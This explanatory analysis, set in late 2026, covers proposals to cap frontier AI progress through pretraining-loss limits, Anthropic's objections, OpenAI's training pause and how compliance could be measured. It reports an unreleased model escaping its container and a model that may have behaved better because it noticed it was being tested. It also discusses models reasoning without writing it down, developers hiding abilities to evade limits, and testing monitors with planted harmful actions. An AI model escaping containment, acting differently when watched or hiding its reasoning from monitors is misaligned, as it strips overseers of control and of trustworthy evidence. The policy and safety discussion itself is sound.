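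There may be little time to agree on a limit. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

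Loss is useful for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number and keeps falling after models have passed most ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they would have some warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Companies cannot yet compare their figures, however, because each tests on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. An outside body could make the figures comparable by testing every model on the same secret test set and dividing the total loss by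 the number of characters.

### Three objections from Anthropic

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and explaining why he would not base a limit on them alone. He values loss as a research tool and for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

He objects first that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 listed his examples, with each model's score on AECI:

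| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are on different scales, but the comparisons within each company are clear. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A loss limit would therefore have missed most of the progress of those years, including the whole shift to reasoning models.

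Kaplan also objects that a limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. They could do so without losing much of the finished model's ability by changing how training ends, adding other training goals, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a bad figure does a company almost no harm. But to score worse on a broad test of ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat deliberately, and auditors could detect such cheating more easily.

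Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could evade such a limit. It could build a very capable model that always gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Because −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite. Auditors would catch this trick at once, but they might not agree on whether a new way of splitting text was a trick or an improvement. They would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

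Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous by encouraging companies to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If one of them accidentally rewards bad behaviour, more training strengthens that behaviour. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. From the smallest pretrained model to the largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

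This is thin evidence for such an important objection. The four models differ in more than size, and the best-scoring one, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test. Kaplan also concedes that stronger pretraining has its own danger, because such models can do more without writing down their reasoning, though he expects the models that monitor them to improve too. The danger of heavier reinforcement learning is plausible, but nobody has compared it with stronger pretraining in equally capable models.

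### What a loss limit could still achieve

Pachocki had listed the gap left by reinforcement learning as a problem with his own proposal. He had also suggested using other measurements alongside loss, so Kaplan's strongest objection applies mainly to a simpler version that uses only loss. Even that version might slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, ability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

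If that held for frontier developers, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the pace, so that a year's progress would take about 23 months. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before, so halving the pace would return the company to its earlier speed. But Ivanov doubts that the result would hold for frontier developers, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the training it still allowed.

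Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that a company might build an AI that outperforms the best human researchers with more reinforcement learning alone. That AI could then find ways around the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Rivals could also steal the methods in the meantime.

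Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, a condition Pachocki's essay doesn't include. A delay gives people more time even if some faster progress follows, and companies could improve a weak standard later. They would prefer to limit the search for better pretraining methods too. That would reduce the backlog but be much harder to enforce, since a new method can start as one researcher's idea.

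### What OpenAI's pause changed

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some measured evidence of what happens when a company restricts only some of its models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its container. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the company's reasons more generally as concerns about security and alignment.

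OpenAI reported that computing for one class of model fell by 59.2% under the restrictions, and that a shift to other models offset about 85% of the fall. If that class had been using 100 units of computing, it would have dropped to about 41, while other models would have used about 50 more, so the total would have fallen by only about nine.

The figures measure computing, so they do not show how much research OpenAI lost. The other models may have been less useful, in which case OpenAI lost more research than the nine units suggest. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in November that pausing the training and evaluation of its top models had come "at a real competitive cost". According to The Rupture Brief, they dated that pause to September, so they may have been describing a later pause than this one. The number of experiments per researcher still reached a record in August,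 which is consistent with staff carrying on with whatever they were allowed to use.

If a model has escaped its container, limiting it by moving its computing to safer models protects people while staff fix the problem. But limiting one model is a poor way to slow research overall, because a company can easily use its chips for something else. A limit on pretraining alone has the same weakness, because the company could move its chips to reinforcement learning. To slow progress as a whole, a limit would have to cover either all the computing a company spends on making models more capable or how capable the resulting models can be.

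### What a workable agreement would need to measure

The simplest quantity to limit is a model's ability after all its training, whether the model is released or used only inside the company. This would close the gap that o3 exposes in a loss limit, but it would come late, because the company would have to build the model before anyone could test it. Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and add broad tests of ability, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how far people remain involved.

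Limits on how capable AI systems may be would not stop companies from stockpiling better methods, so inspectors would also need to know how much computing power goes into capabilities research. Larsen and colleagues discuss moving some of that computing power to other work, though a company could move it back and catch up quickly. Anthropic already publishes a breakdown of its computing use and the share of its research that AI performs. To verify such figures, inspectors would need access to the company's records of what its chips had run. They would also have to decide whether work that helps both safety and capabilities counts towards a limit on computing for capabilities research.

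The agreement would also need a definite condition for lifting the limit, because each company could declare that it had met a vague one such as "better monitoring". Evaluators could plant a fixed set of harmful actions among a model's ordinary work and require the monitors to catch, say, 99% of them. If a monitor caught all of 300 planted actions, evaluators could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of actions like those. It could still miss kinds of harm that nobody had thought to plant.

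Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, according to 机器之心. Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days before using a newly trained model for capabilities research, so that evaluators could test it before it helped build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

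As of early December 2026, the companies' positions differed widely in how much they required of them:

| Developer | What it has done or promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run to January; is moving over 100 technical staff to safety; promised embedded evaluators; expects to pause if other leading developers verifiably do | Who would verify a joint pause, and what would trigger it |
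| OpenAI | Paused some frontier training; published its loss figures; promised embedded evaluators; proposed common limits | The value of the first limit, and who would judge compliance |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay | How much it would slow down |
| SpaceX | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay | How much it would slow down |

All four have also agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, with Google signing for DeepMind, but an audit of safety controls doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI. No Chinese developer has made a comparable commitment that Amodei or the other company leaders could cite. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point". If the loss of OpenAI's models keeps falling at this year's rate, it will reach the range that worries him by February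 or March 2027, soon after Anthropic plans to start its next pretraining run.
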